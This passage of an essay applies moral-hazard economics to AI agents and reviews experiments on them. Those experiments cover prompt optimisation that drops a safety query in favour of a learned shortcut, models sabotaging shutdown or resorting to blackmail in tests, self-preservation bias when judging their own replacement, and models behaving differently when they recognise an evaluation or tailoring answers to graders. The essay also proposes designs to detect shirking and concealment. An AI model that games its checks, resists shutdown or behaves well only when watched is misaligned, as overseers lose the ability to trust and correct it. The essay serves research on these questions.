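Both agents do best when both query. But an agent that queries alone loses 0.10, so querying is worthwhile only if the other agent is at least 90% likely to query too.

Malenfant ran the game with 18 models, 14 of them open-weight. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents always queried and the team always succeeded. The team succeeded 77.8% of the time with Claude Opus 4.8, 22.2% with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and never with Anthropic's Fable 5. Eight of the open-weight models never succeeded either, often for reasons other than selfishness, so someone who saw only the team results could easily have blamed moral hazard by mistake. Gemma-2-2B queried 77.8% of the time, but its warnings led to the right final choice only 9.2% of the time. Mistral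 NeMo 12B rarely answered in the required format.

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script that always queried and always heeded a warning. Team success was now worth 1 in total, and the experiment varied the share *α* of it that went to the AI agent. The script's own warning earned the agent its 0.15 whatever it did. Querying therefore added *α* − *k*, where *k* is the price of the query, and answering its own question added 0.35. A self-interested agent queries if

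*α* − *k* ≥ 0.35, that is, if *α* ≥ 0.35 + *k*.

At a price of 0.10, the agent needs a share of 0.45 to gain from making the query. The query always benefits the pair, since it adds 1 to their joint earnings and uses up at most 0.75. An agent that skips it because its share is small is therefore shirking in the economist's sense.

Five models took this test, each making 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of price and share. Three had a measurable switching point, the share at which they began to query more than half the time.

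| Model | Average gap between predicted and actual switching point | Queried when it lost by doing so | Queried at an exact tie | Queried when it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | None found | 70.2% | 79.3% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | None found | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

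Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model from Nvidia, behaved like textbook self-interested agents, never querying in 1,395 choices where querying would have left them worse off. Opus's small gap is misleading because it reflects only choices near the boundary. Opus queried 14.8% of the time when querying lost it 0.05, but about 59% of the time when querying lost it more. A self-interested agent would become less willing to query as its losses grew.

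Arithmetic mistakes do not explain the generosity. All five models answered correctly at least 99.7% of the time when asked which choice had the higher payoff. Fable typically calculated that querying would reduce its payoff by 0.05, then wrote that it would not trade the other agent's safety for so small a gain. However, the prompt required a one-line rationale that checked the payoff and then either safety or format, which may have drawn attention to safety.

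Fable was far less generous in the full game, where it queried 55.6% of the time when queries were free and 5.6% of the time when they cost 0.15. In the scripted version, it knew for certain that skipping the query would lead the other agent to an unsafe choice, which may account for some of the difference.

Sol changed in the opposite direction. If both agents query, each earns 0.65 − *k*, which beats the 0.35 each gets when both answer their own questions, as long as *k* is below 0.30. But once *k* exceeds 0.15, each would earn more by leaving the querying to the other. Sol still queried about 80% of the time at prices of 0.20 and 0.25, and almost stopped at 0.40. A fixed taste for its own payoff can't easily explain why Sol regularly paid for another agent's benefit under these rules but never did under another set.

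### Success without the query

Malenfant also let models improve their own prompts using a method called GEPA, in which a model reviews its past attempts and their scores, then rewrites its instructions to score higher. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

Malenfant had deliberately designed the game so that the most valuable option was always the unsafe one. Muse had found this pattern, and its new prompts told it to assume the pattern held and take the next most valuable option. Two agents who do this and also answer their own questions correctly can earn 1.00 each, compared with 0.55 if both query. When Malenfant removed the link between value and danger, the rewritten prompts succeeded 12.5% of the time. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, they never succeeded. Muse's original prompt, which still relied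 on queries, succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in those conditions.

The shortcut was reasonable while the pattern held, since the agents had no reason to pay for a fact they could predict. But the principal could not tell from the results which method the agents were using. GEPA produced three prompts for Opus that all reached 100% success in the original game. Opus queried every time with one prompt and almost never with the other two. A principal who paid for team success would have paid the same amount under all three, and would have discovered the difference only when the pattern changed.

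This resembles hidden action, but it did not require the agent to dislike effort. The search for a higher score removed the query, as happens in specification gaming. Malenfant designed a second method in which a query earned credit only if it improved the result by more than it cost, and the training cases looked identical but had different hidden dangers. With that method, Muse queried every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

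### Obedience or self-interest

In the scripted test, the prompt stated the model's private payoff, which Malenfant describes as its assigned objective. On that description, Sol followed its instructions and Fable put safety above them. Sol never queried at a loss, but this could be because it wanted the payoff or because it followed the prompt exactly, and the results would be the same either way.

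In the moral hazard model, the agent brings to the job a preference that the principal would rather he did not have. Holmström's repairman prefers to work less without being told to. If the owner had told him to maximise his own earnings and he then skimped on the repair, the fault would be hers alone.

Other experiments that Malenfant cites have the same ambiguity. Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT models prompts describing cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish roles, and the models' donations and cooperation changed to match. Kirshner and colleagues (2025) had language models play both employer and worker in a repeated moral hazard game. The employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to trust, and more deliberation brought play closer to what theory predicts. This shows that the models can work out an economic game, but it is weak evidence about whether they have stakes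 in games that nobody has described to them.

An economist could fairly say that the distinction doesn't matter for a task with stated payoffs, because the theory requires only that the agent behave as if it were maximising something. But most users don't state payoffs. The user with the missing database tables did not say how much a correct report was worth to the agent, and Sol's behaviour in the game gives no reason to expect that the agent had assigned it a value.

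The remedies differ too. If an agent skips tests because its prompt tells it to save tokens, the developer can change the prompt. If the agent has acquired a preference for saving tokens, changing the prompt might help very little.

### Promised tips and bonuses

A tip should be a cleaner test, because it offers the model money without telling it to pursue the money. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested tips on GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. They used 11 kinds of task, mostly short judgements such as whether a film review is favourable. Some prompts ended with the promise of a tip for a perfect response, and others with a statement that there would be no tip.

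| Ending of the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a tip | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| No tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

The smallest model gained about 10 percentage points when promised $1, but it also gained 7.6 points when the researchers rephrased the question as a command and offered nothing. It seems to have been sensitive to changes in wording in general, and the tip was one such change. The two larger Llama models got steadily worse as the tip grew, whereas a worker who wanted the money would not do worse for $1,000 than for $1. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly changed.

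These models are now old, but more recent ones react even less. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and copying distorted text. Each model did each task 20 times under each condition. The models answered 68.1% of the items correctly when told there was no payment and 68.6% when promised $0.50 for each correct answer. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either.

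An average could hide gains in some models and losses in others. Belotti and colleagues checked each combination of model and task and found that most differences were within 10 percentage points (two answers out of 20), with no consistent direction. Several p-values in their tables are above 1, which is impossible for a probability, so those tests need correcting. The raw averages are clear enough without the tests. Even with 3,680 answers in each condition, the study might have missed an effect of one or two percentage points.

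The models got 100% of the additions right but only 27.2% of the zero-counting problems and 25.0% of the sudokus. They had room to improve on the last two tasks, but money did not help. One would expect this of an agent that is already trying but lacks the ability, as Kolt suggests many AI agents do.

Belotti and colleagues go further and explain the result by saying that language models have no effort to adjust, because a model's architecture fixes the computation for each question. That claim is too strong for models that can vary how long they reason before answering. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a promise of money cut the average answer of a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, from 452 tokens to 440, and the threat of losing money raised it to 470. Performance fell slightly with the promise and did not measurably change with the threat. The promise also raised the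 motivation that the model reported beforehand from 81.0 to 85.0, so a model's reported motivation may be a poor guide to its performance.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) told two models that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success" and compared their work with work done under a neutral prompt. A program checked every answer in the 240 runs. The paper concludes that such a message is not an incentive, because it changes neither what the agent can do nor what it receives. The models did not overclaim, even though the wording invited them to demonstrate success whether or not they had achieved it. The paper limits that finding to short tasks with an outside check. A long coding session in which the user relies on the agent's report does not fit that description.

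That limit applies to most of this evidence, because none of these puzzles gave the agent much reason to skimp. Skipping a few seconds of mental arithmetic gains a shirker very little, and Belotti and colleagues had already prompted every model to be as accurate as possible. A long, tedious job such as checking 400 links would be a better test.

A lack of response to promised money also has more than one possible explanation. Effort may be no burden to the model, the model may have no use for money, or it may not believe the promise. Disbelief would be sensible, since language models cannot yet accept tips, as Salinas and Morstatter note.

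A developer could instead make an offer it intended to honour, such as keeping a model's weights in storage or giving money to a cause the model had chosen, in return for the model's honest reports of its own failures. This could work as an incentive only if the model cared about what happened after the current session and had grounds to trust the developer. The developer would also need to know what the model valued to set the offer high enough, and Mistral's answers suggest that asking the model would not settle that question. An offer might still be worth making to a model that had such preferences, but the tipping results can't show whether any model does.

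### Threats of replacement and shutdown

Replacement is a more plausible stake for an AI agent than money, because a model that pursues any goal has a reason to stay in use. The best-known example is the blackmail experiments by Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces passages from their account as survey material. In those passages, the researchers attribute the harmful behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion, and say they knew of no such case in real use.

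Rauba and colleagues conclude from these experiments that a threat can be enough without a conflict over goals. That would count as a response to the model's own stakes. But the scenario also gave the model a secret and a deadline, much as a thriller with a blackmail plot might. A model trained on human writing might produce the blackmail because it fits the story. The model's written reasoning does not rule this out, since characters in thrillers also reason strategically.

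Shutdown tests are simpler, but the assigned task makes their results harder to interpret. According to *Misalignment Bounty* (2025), OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites resistance rates of up to 97% in models trying to complete a task, also against explicit instructions. Rates that far apart must depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

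A model that cares only about its task has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not then finish the work. The models disobeyed a direct instruction, which is some evidence against plain obedience but does not show that they valued their own survival. If they disobeyed in order to finish the task, they were not shirking.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) also declines to infer a motive or intention from a preference for continuing, which it tests by having a very small model choose between continuing and stopping in invented scenarios. It cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, in which models that had received more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. If training produces the preference, it may be a learned way of answering such questions or a real disposition that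 would show in what the model does, and a questionnaire cannot distinguish the two.

The most useful design changes the model's role while keeping the facts the same. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to judge whether a company should replace one AI system with another. As *Existential Indifference* describes the test, the model is sometimes the current system and sometimes its proposed replacement. A model shows bias if it invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement.

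Calling the successor a "competitor" increased the bias by 5 percentage points. Calling it a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the current model reduced resistance to the upgrade by 8.7 points in models that answer directly and by 16.5 points in models that reason first. Telling the model to be honest, helpful and harmless had no clear effect. Even a direct order to accept replacement did not remove the bias, so the paper infers that self-preservation is an objective that competes with the instructions.

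A disinterested consultant would also recommend a fine-tuned version of the current system more readily than a rival's product, because it is usually a less risky upgrade. The role swap should cancel out reasons that apply equally from both sides, so this probably explains only part of the shift. It is harder to rule out that the model was playing the part of an incumbent, as a lawyer argues for whichever client she has. The prompt assigned the role, and no company was about to replace anything.

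### Changing the stakes while the instructions stay fixed

An experiment could separate these readings by giving every session the same task and instructions and varying only what happens to the model afterwards. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program, and checking the repair properly is tedious. A notice in the project's files describes how the company will use the results, but doesn't say what anyone wants the agent to do. In one version, the results have no consequences. In another, they determine whether the company replaces this model, and in a third, whether it replaces an unrelated model in a different department.

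The third version, in which another model faces replacement, is included because a serious consequence might make a model more careful just by suggesting that the work is important. An obedient model should behave the same way in all three versions, since the instructions are the same. A model that takes consequences as a sign of importance should check more whether it or the other model faces replacement. Only a self-interested model should check more when it faces replacement itself but not when the other model does.

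The notice could also make replacement depend on either whether the program works or whether the final report says it works. A self-interested agent would test more carefully under the first rule and make more confident claims under the second. An honest but incompetent agent would not change its behavior under either rule. If false claims became more common only when the agent's future depended on the report, that would be good evidence of moral hazard in the kind of case the database user met.

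A model may recognise an invented notice as a test and so not believe it. Højmark and colleagues got around this problem by changing a model's beliefs through training, and an experimenter could do the same with beliefs about replacement. In their experiment, the late version of o3 followed the grader even when the documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, so it was not just doing what the company wished. It may have been responding to what approval would bring it, but a habit of pleasing graders would produce the same behaviour. Their experiment varied what the grader approved of, and an experiment that varies what approval does for the model is still needed.

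The experiment would not be difficult to run. Detecting a rise in careful checking from 60% to 70% of sessions, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 350 sessions per version. All the sessions would come from one model with one set of weights, so a clear result for Sol would not carry over to Fable.

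## Whether the errors are random, systematic or dependent on being watched

Repeating a task is easier than changing what an AI agent stands to gain, and it helps separate random errors from recurring ones, such as those caused by gaps in knowledge or trained shortcuts. An agent that shirks or conceals will also make recurring errors, but only while it expects not to be watched.

### Bias and variance

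Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 for a model whose answers are right on average but wrong in individual runs.

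One of the tasks was SWE-bench, in which coding agents repair faults in real programs and automatic tests check the result. A test that the agent passes with probability *p* adds 1 − *p* to the error, of which (1 − *p*)² is squared bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance.

| Agent | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same 3 tests in every run | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
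| Fails each of the 10 tests in 30% of runs | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Fails each of the 10 tests in 10% of runs | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first two agents both pass seven tests on average, but only the second of them is worth running again, because it may produce a better repair. The third agent makes the fewest errors but has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure depends on the make-up of the errors, not their number.

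The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, an open-weight family in several sizes. Besides SWE-bench, the tests were GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four possible answers), MMLU (a broader set of knowledge questions) and questions about safety, including one about disconnecting the model. The work dates from summer 2025, and newer models may err differently.

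On every task, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Sonnet 4 responded differently to the disconnection question in nearly every run. Models reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty alone might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. Errors were substantially more incoherent in the longer runs, although both halves were about equally accurate. Giving the models a larger reasoning allowance slightly reduced incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4.

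On MMLU, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. In a separate toy task, where models learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. As models grow, they seem to learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably.

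### What the split cannot show

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would not necessarily favour noise over moral hazard as the explanation, because outcomes can vary between runs even when the agent's conduct does not. The idle worker in the bonus example makes the same choice every time and succeeds one time in three by luck. On a pass-or-fail measure, his error-incoherence is 1/3, while the diligent worker, who succeeds two times in three, scores 2/3. We can therefore learn little from a high score about whether an agent tried.

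Measuring effort requires looking at the agent's actions, for example by counting how many times in 30 identical sessions it started the server before reporting. A self-interested agent facing identical terms should nearly always make the same choice. In Malenfant's scripted game, GPT-5.6 Sol varied its choice only at an exact tie. If an agent checks its work in about half of identical sessions, either the private cost and the benefit almost balance or the agent is not weighing them at all. Strategic randomness is an exception, since a poker player who bluffs on only some hands may be playing very well.

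Gaming can also look like noise. Suppose a model games its tests in 14% of runs, about the highest rate that Thaman found. If an honest run counts as correct, the error is 0.14, the squared bias is about 0.02 and the variance is about 0.12. Variance would then make up 86% of the error, even though every lapse raised the model's score. Checking whether the errors all go in the same direction, as well as whether they recur, would help distinguish gaming from noise.

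Hägele and colleagues did not set out to study gaming, and they believe the training targets relevant to their tasks matched the designers' intentions reasonably well. Where a target is flawed, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because the other parts of the error shrink. Their findings are therefore not evidence against the view that training builds errors in, and they conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

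### The dispute over "incoherence"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the "Hot Mess" paper gives "incoherent" a technical meaning but draws conclusions from the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would count as extremely incoherent, but this does not show that it would fail to pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

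One of the paper's authors accepted part of this, saying that the name had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The measure compares separate runs and does not show whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other. This matters a lot for long tasks, where an agent might make a false assumption in its first few minutes and build on it for hours, with a different false assumption in each run. Its error-incoherence would be high, but a user who ran it once would see it consistently pursue the wrong thing.

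The critic also said that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that in two of the three settings the paper compares, the errors of more intelligent systems were more incoherent. He said he claimed only that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce incoherence. Those two settings are the toy task and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, organisations and well-known humans by intelligence and coherence. Neither measures the errors of working AI agents, and the one setting that used existing language models gave the mixed result. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their blog post to call the relationship inconsistent and to say throughout that they mean incoherence in errors.

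Small models in the toy task miss the target because they lack the ability, and the critic also argues that this differs from having a propensity to aim elsewhere. Sohl-Dickstein said he was confused by the distinction and defended simple, measurable quantities as the best guide to future systems. They may well be, but the distinction matters for moral hazard because an employer cares a lot whether a worker can't do the job or won't. Both would show up as bias, and no number of repeated runs would tell them apart.

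The critic also thinks the paper assumes away models that scheme. Sohl-Dickstein answered that scheming is a clear case of bias, because a schemer consistently achieves an outcome that people do not want. This is true if the test catches the outcome, but a model that behaves well whenever somebody measures it adds nothing to the measured bias or variance.

Another critic disputes the evidence on reasoning length. Comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question controls for difficulty, but a longer argument can probably make more of the answer options look plausible. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. This is a fair objection to the claim that models lose their way as they reason, but it matters less to a user deciding whether to rerun an agent, because the answers vary just as much under either explanation.

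A third critic argues that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, never seek a fact that was one command away, or know everything relevant and still choose badly. The critic suggests repeating the forgotten instruction just before the decision, then prompting the agent to look for missing information, and seeing which failures remain. The critic expects the first kind to account for most of the incoherence but has not run the tests. The database user encountered the second kind, which is also what shirking would look like. If prompting the agent to look fixed the problem, the cause could still be carelessness or skimping, but not a lack of skill.

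### Voting among repeated runs

The distinction between noise and systematic error has a practical use, because a user can remove noise by running an agent several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose each run errs 10% of the time. If the runs err independently, a majority of three is wrong when two err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If each run errs 10% of the time and the errors are independent, taking the majority answer of three runs reduces the error rate to 2.8%. If the runs always err together, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the user has paid for two extra runs without gaining accuracy.

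Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, works out the cases in between for questions with two possible answers. Liu assumes that some questions are harder than others but that runs on the same question are independent. Two runs per question, on questions with known answers, are then enough to limit what a vote can achieve. With a 10% error rate, Liu's formulas give these limits:

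| Correlation between runs | Both of two runs err | Error after a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.8% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 4.3–7.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 6–10.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 7.9–11.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Voting across runs is certain to help only if the chance that exactly one of two runs errs is more than twice the chance that both do. At an error rate of 10%, the correlation between the two runs' errors must be below about 0.44.

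Taking a majority vote can also make errors more frequent, because it reinforces whatever the agent usually does. If an agent answers a question correctly one time in three, the majority of three independent attempts is correct only 26% of the time. Repetition still helps a user who can recognise a correct answer without relying on the vote.

Evidence on single models suggests that short answers contain little random error that repeated runs could remove. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models voted on behalf of individual people. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and Meta's Llama did so for 84–90%. The error for the worst-represented group was about the same with five runs as with one. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on legal documents and found that voting among three identical requests changed the accuracy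 of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers that 53 people had sampled from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models with their own prompts. On GPQA, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every person who ran it. Some of this consistency depended on the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the model's usual answer kept the same content for only 56% of the questions. Repeating a prompt exactly can therefore make an error look more deeply rooted than it is, so a good rerun should also vary incidental details such as the order of options.

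Most of these results come from short answers, and variance's share of error rises with length, so they don't necessarily contradict Hägele and colleagues. But models that reason before answering can also make consistent errors. In a small check by Ding, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a consistent answer to 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

### Errors that different models share

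Users sometimes ask several different models and take the majority answer, hoping the models will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against one-third for random choice. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and among more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

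The gain from a vote depends on the effective number of independent votes. For *N* voters whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, it is

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. Assigning different reasoning strategies to the attempts did not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. On one set of sentences, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best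 member 84.2%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in the first set, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

How often models make the same error varies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on GPQA. When at least one model in a pair erred, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. Some of the overlap comes from flaws in the tests. Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so models can be marked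 wrong for agreeing on the right answer.

Errors shared by models from rival companies are more likely to come from similar training data, similar training methods or misleading questions than from one company's pricing or one model's disposition. But most of the evidence for shared errors comes from multiple-choice questions, and false reports by coding agents may overlap less across models.

Shared errors also weaken oversight by AI. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes that it would also have made. If a human inspector passed that much bad work, an economist might suspect the inspector of laziness or of taking bribes from the worker. A model can pass the same work while checking as carefully as it can. Replacing it with a person, or with a program that runs the code, tests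 whether the checker contributed to the errors getting through.

### Behaviour under observation

A noisy or incompetent agent should err as often when nobody is watching as when somebody is. An agent that shirks or has something to hide should take more care when it expects a check. Comparing error rates with and without observation is therefore the most direct test of moral hazard, but it works only if the agent cannot tell that it is being tested.

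Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is under test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes for real and never in those it recognises as tests. The measured rate is 9.8% at 2% awareness and 7.9% at 20.6%. A developer comparing the two versions might wrongly conclude that training had reduced misbehaviour, although the test would still reveal most of it. At 90% awareness the measured rate would be 1%, and the test would be nearly useless.

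Test awareness could affect behaviour more or less than a given awareness figure implies. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so figures based on that reasoning would be too low. Recognition may also be most common in the contrived scenarios that researchers write to tempt a model. But a model that recognises a test may behave no differently, just as an honest employee does not change his accounts when he learns that an auditor is coming.

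Anthropic reports that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 tailored their answers to a likely grader, much as a worker concentrates on the parts of the job he knows the boss inspects. The similarity is limited, because nothing suggests that these versions wanted to avoid work.

Agents do not always behave better when they think they are being watched. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a check on their methods, so they looked for a way around it. A model may also take a contrived scenario for fiction and behave worse in it than it would in a real one. When observation changes an agent's behaviour, the direction of the change therefore matters as much as its size.

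An experimenter could vary what an agent is told about review during ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program and write its documentation. A notice in the project's files says that a reviewer will run the program, that a reviewer will read only the documentation, or that nobody will review anything. An agent that treats any mention of a reviewer as a sign that the task is important should do better on both parts in the first two versions than in the third. A shirker should improve only the part that the reviewer will see, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts for a worker whose employer measures half of the job. If the errors come from incompetence or noise, quality should be the same in all three versions.

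A positive result would not prove that effort is a burden to the agent. Training might have taught it to be careful in settings that resemble graded ones, and a notice about a reviewer could trigger that habit. Varying the length of the check would help distinguish these explanations, since length should affect an agent that is shirking but not one that is acting out of habit.

### Three tests together

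In the database case, the user could first rerun the session 30 times. If the agent added the useless calls and claimed success in nearly all of them, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Next, the user could change the checker by accepting a report only if it contained the server's output after a restart. If the agent then found and repaired the fault, it already had the skill. The remaining explanations would be a habit of claiming success, a reluctance to check, or a failure to think of checking. The notices about a reviewer could help to distinguish these.

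A company that wants to save tokens complicates all three tests. The user can detect the company's influence by running the same model through a different vendor, or by comparing results before and after the vendor learns of an audit. The table lists the tendencies each explanation predicts, though real errors may have more than one cause.

| Explanation | Rerun the same task | Change the checker | Change the apparent observation |
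|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The error often disappears or takes another form | Errors stay as common, though the new checker may catch different ones | No change |
| Honest incompetence | The same error returns, or another wrong answer replaces it | The work stays as poor | No change |
| Specification gaming out of habit | The shortcut recurs, and the lapses all favour the score | Honest work returns if the new checker closes the shortcut and the agent has the skill | Little change, unless the notice resembles training |
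| Pursuit of the grader's approval | The agent keeps doing what it believes the grader rewards | Conduct shifts towards what the agent believes the new checker rewards | Change only if the agent takes the observer for its grader |
| Shirking | The agent skips the same tedious steps | Effort moves to whatever the new checker covers | More care where the agent expects a check |
| Concealment by a hidden disposition | The misconduct returns whenever the agent expects to get away with it | The misconduct stops, or moves to what the new checker misses | Less misconduct when the agent believes someone is watching |
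| Economising by the vendor | Errors differ between vendors of the same model | Quality rises if the vendor's pay depends on the new checker | Quality rises if the vendor expects an audit, and a notice to the agent alone has no effect |

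## Which principal-agent tools work without wages, careers or dismissal

Most tools that employers use give workers a reason to do what the employer wants, and also help the employer learn about them or choose between candidates. When the auto-glass company switched to piece rates, about half of the extra output came from people working harder, and the rest came from a change in who chose to work there. An AI agent that has no use for money will not work harder for it, but a tool can still help people learn about agents or choose between them, and sometimes that is most of its value.

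Economists' tools also go well beyond pay. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström describes how his work moved from models of pay for performance to models in which firms make extensive use of non-financial instruments. Rauba and colleagues split any scheme into a decision rule, which limits what can happen, and a transfer rule, which assigns payments and penalties. The agent's payoff is then

*u*(*x*, *θ*) + *m*,

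where *x* is the outcome, *θ* is the agent's private type and *m* is the transfer. If the agent does not care about *m*, the transfer rule has no effect on it, but the decision rule still restricts *x*.

### Pay, warranties and bonds

Wages play a "dual role" (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984, *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*) because they steer workers to jobs and give them a reason to make an effort. An AI agent does not look for jobs, and in the experiments with tips and bonuses, promising it money did not reliably improve its work. Both roles still apply to the company behind the agent, since payment by results can give a vendor a reason to use a better model and can show which vendors trust their own product.

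Rauba and colleagues mention the warranty on a used car, which a seller can offer to show that the car is sound. Suppose one vendor's AI agent gets 2% of jobs wrong and another's gets 10% wrong. A warranty that pays the customer 100 for each error costs the first vendor an average of 2 per job and the second vendor 10. If customers will pay 5 more for a job with a warranty, the first vendor gains 3 per job by offering one. The second would lose 5, so only the better vendor offers it.

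This assumes that vendors know their own error rates. A vendor that wrongly believes its rate is 2% will offer the warranty too, and customers will learn nothing from it. The warranty will still compensate them, because they will receive 10 per job on average for the extra 5 they paid.

Payment by results also shifts risk to whoever is paid, and Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a tension between allocating risk and rewarding work. An AI agent with no savings has no money at risk, but a small vendor that earns nothing when its agent fails may not survive a bad month. The vendor will therefore want a higher price.

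Shapiro and Stiglitz consider having the worker hand over money in advance and lose it if the employer catches him shirking. They see two problems. The worker may not have the money, and the employer is tempted to accuse him falsely and keep it, because outsiders cannot easily observe how hard he worked. An AI vendor is more likely to have the money, and an arbitrator can examine its agent's logs. The logs only partly solve the second problem, because they show what the agent did more clearly than whether the work was good enough.

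### Dismissal and replacement

An employer who cannot judge effort from results can threaten to fire anyone she catches idling. Shapiro and Stiglitz worked out when this is enough. Suppose she catches an idle worker with probability *q* each month, effort costs him *e* a month, and losing the job would cost him *L*, the difference between what the job and unemployment are worth to him. He works if

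*qL* ≥ *e*.

If effort costs a worker 10 and his employer catches idlers 5% of the time, the job has to be worth at least 200 more to him than unemployment. A worker who could get an identical job the next morning would lose nothing by being dismissed, so he would shirk. Employers therefore pay more than the going wage. But when all employers do this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly.

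The lowest wage that prevents shirking, if there are no unemployment benefits, is

*w* = *e* + (*e*/*q*)(*a* + *b* + *r*),

where *a* is the rate at which unemployed people find work, *b* is the rate at which workers lose their jobs for other reasons and *r* is the interest rate. With *b* at 2% a month and *r* at 1%, the wage has to be 50 if finding a job takes about six months. If it takes about one month, the wage has to be 216.

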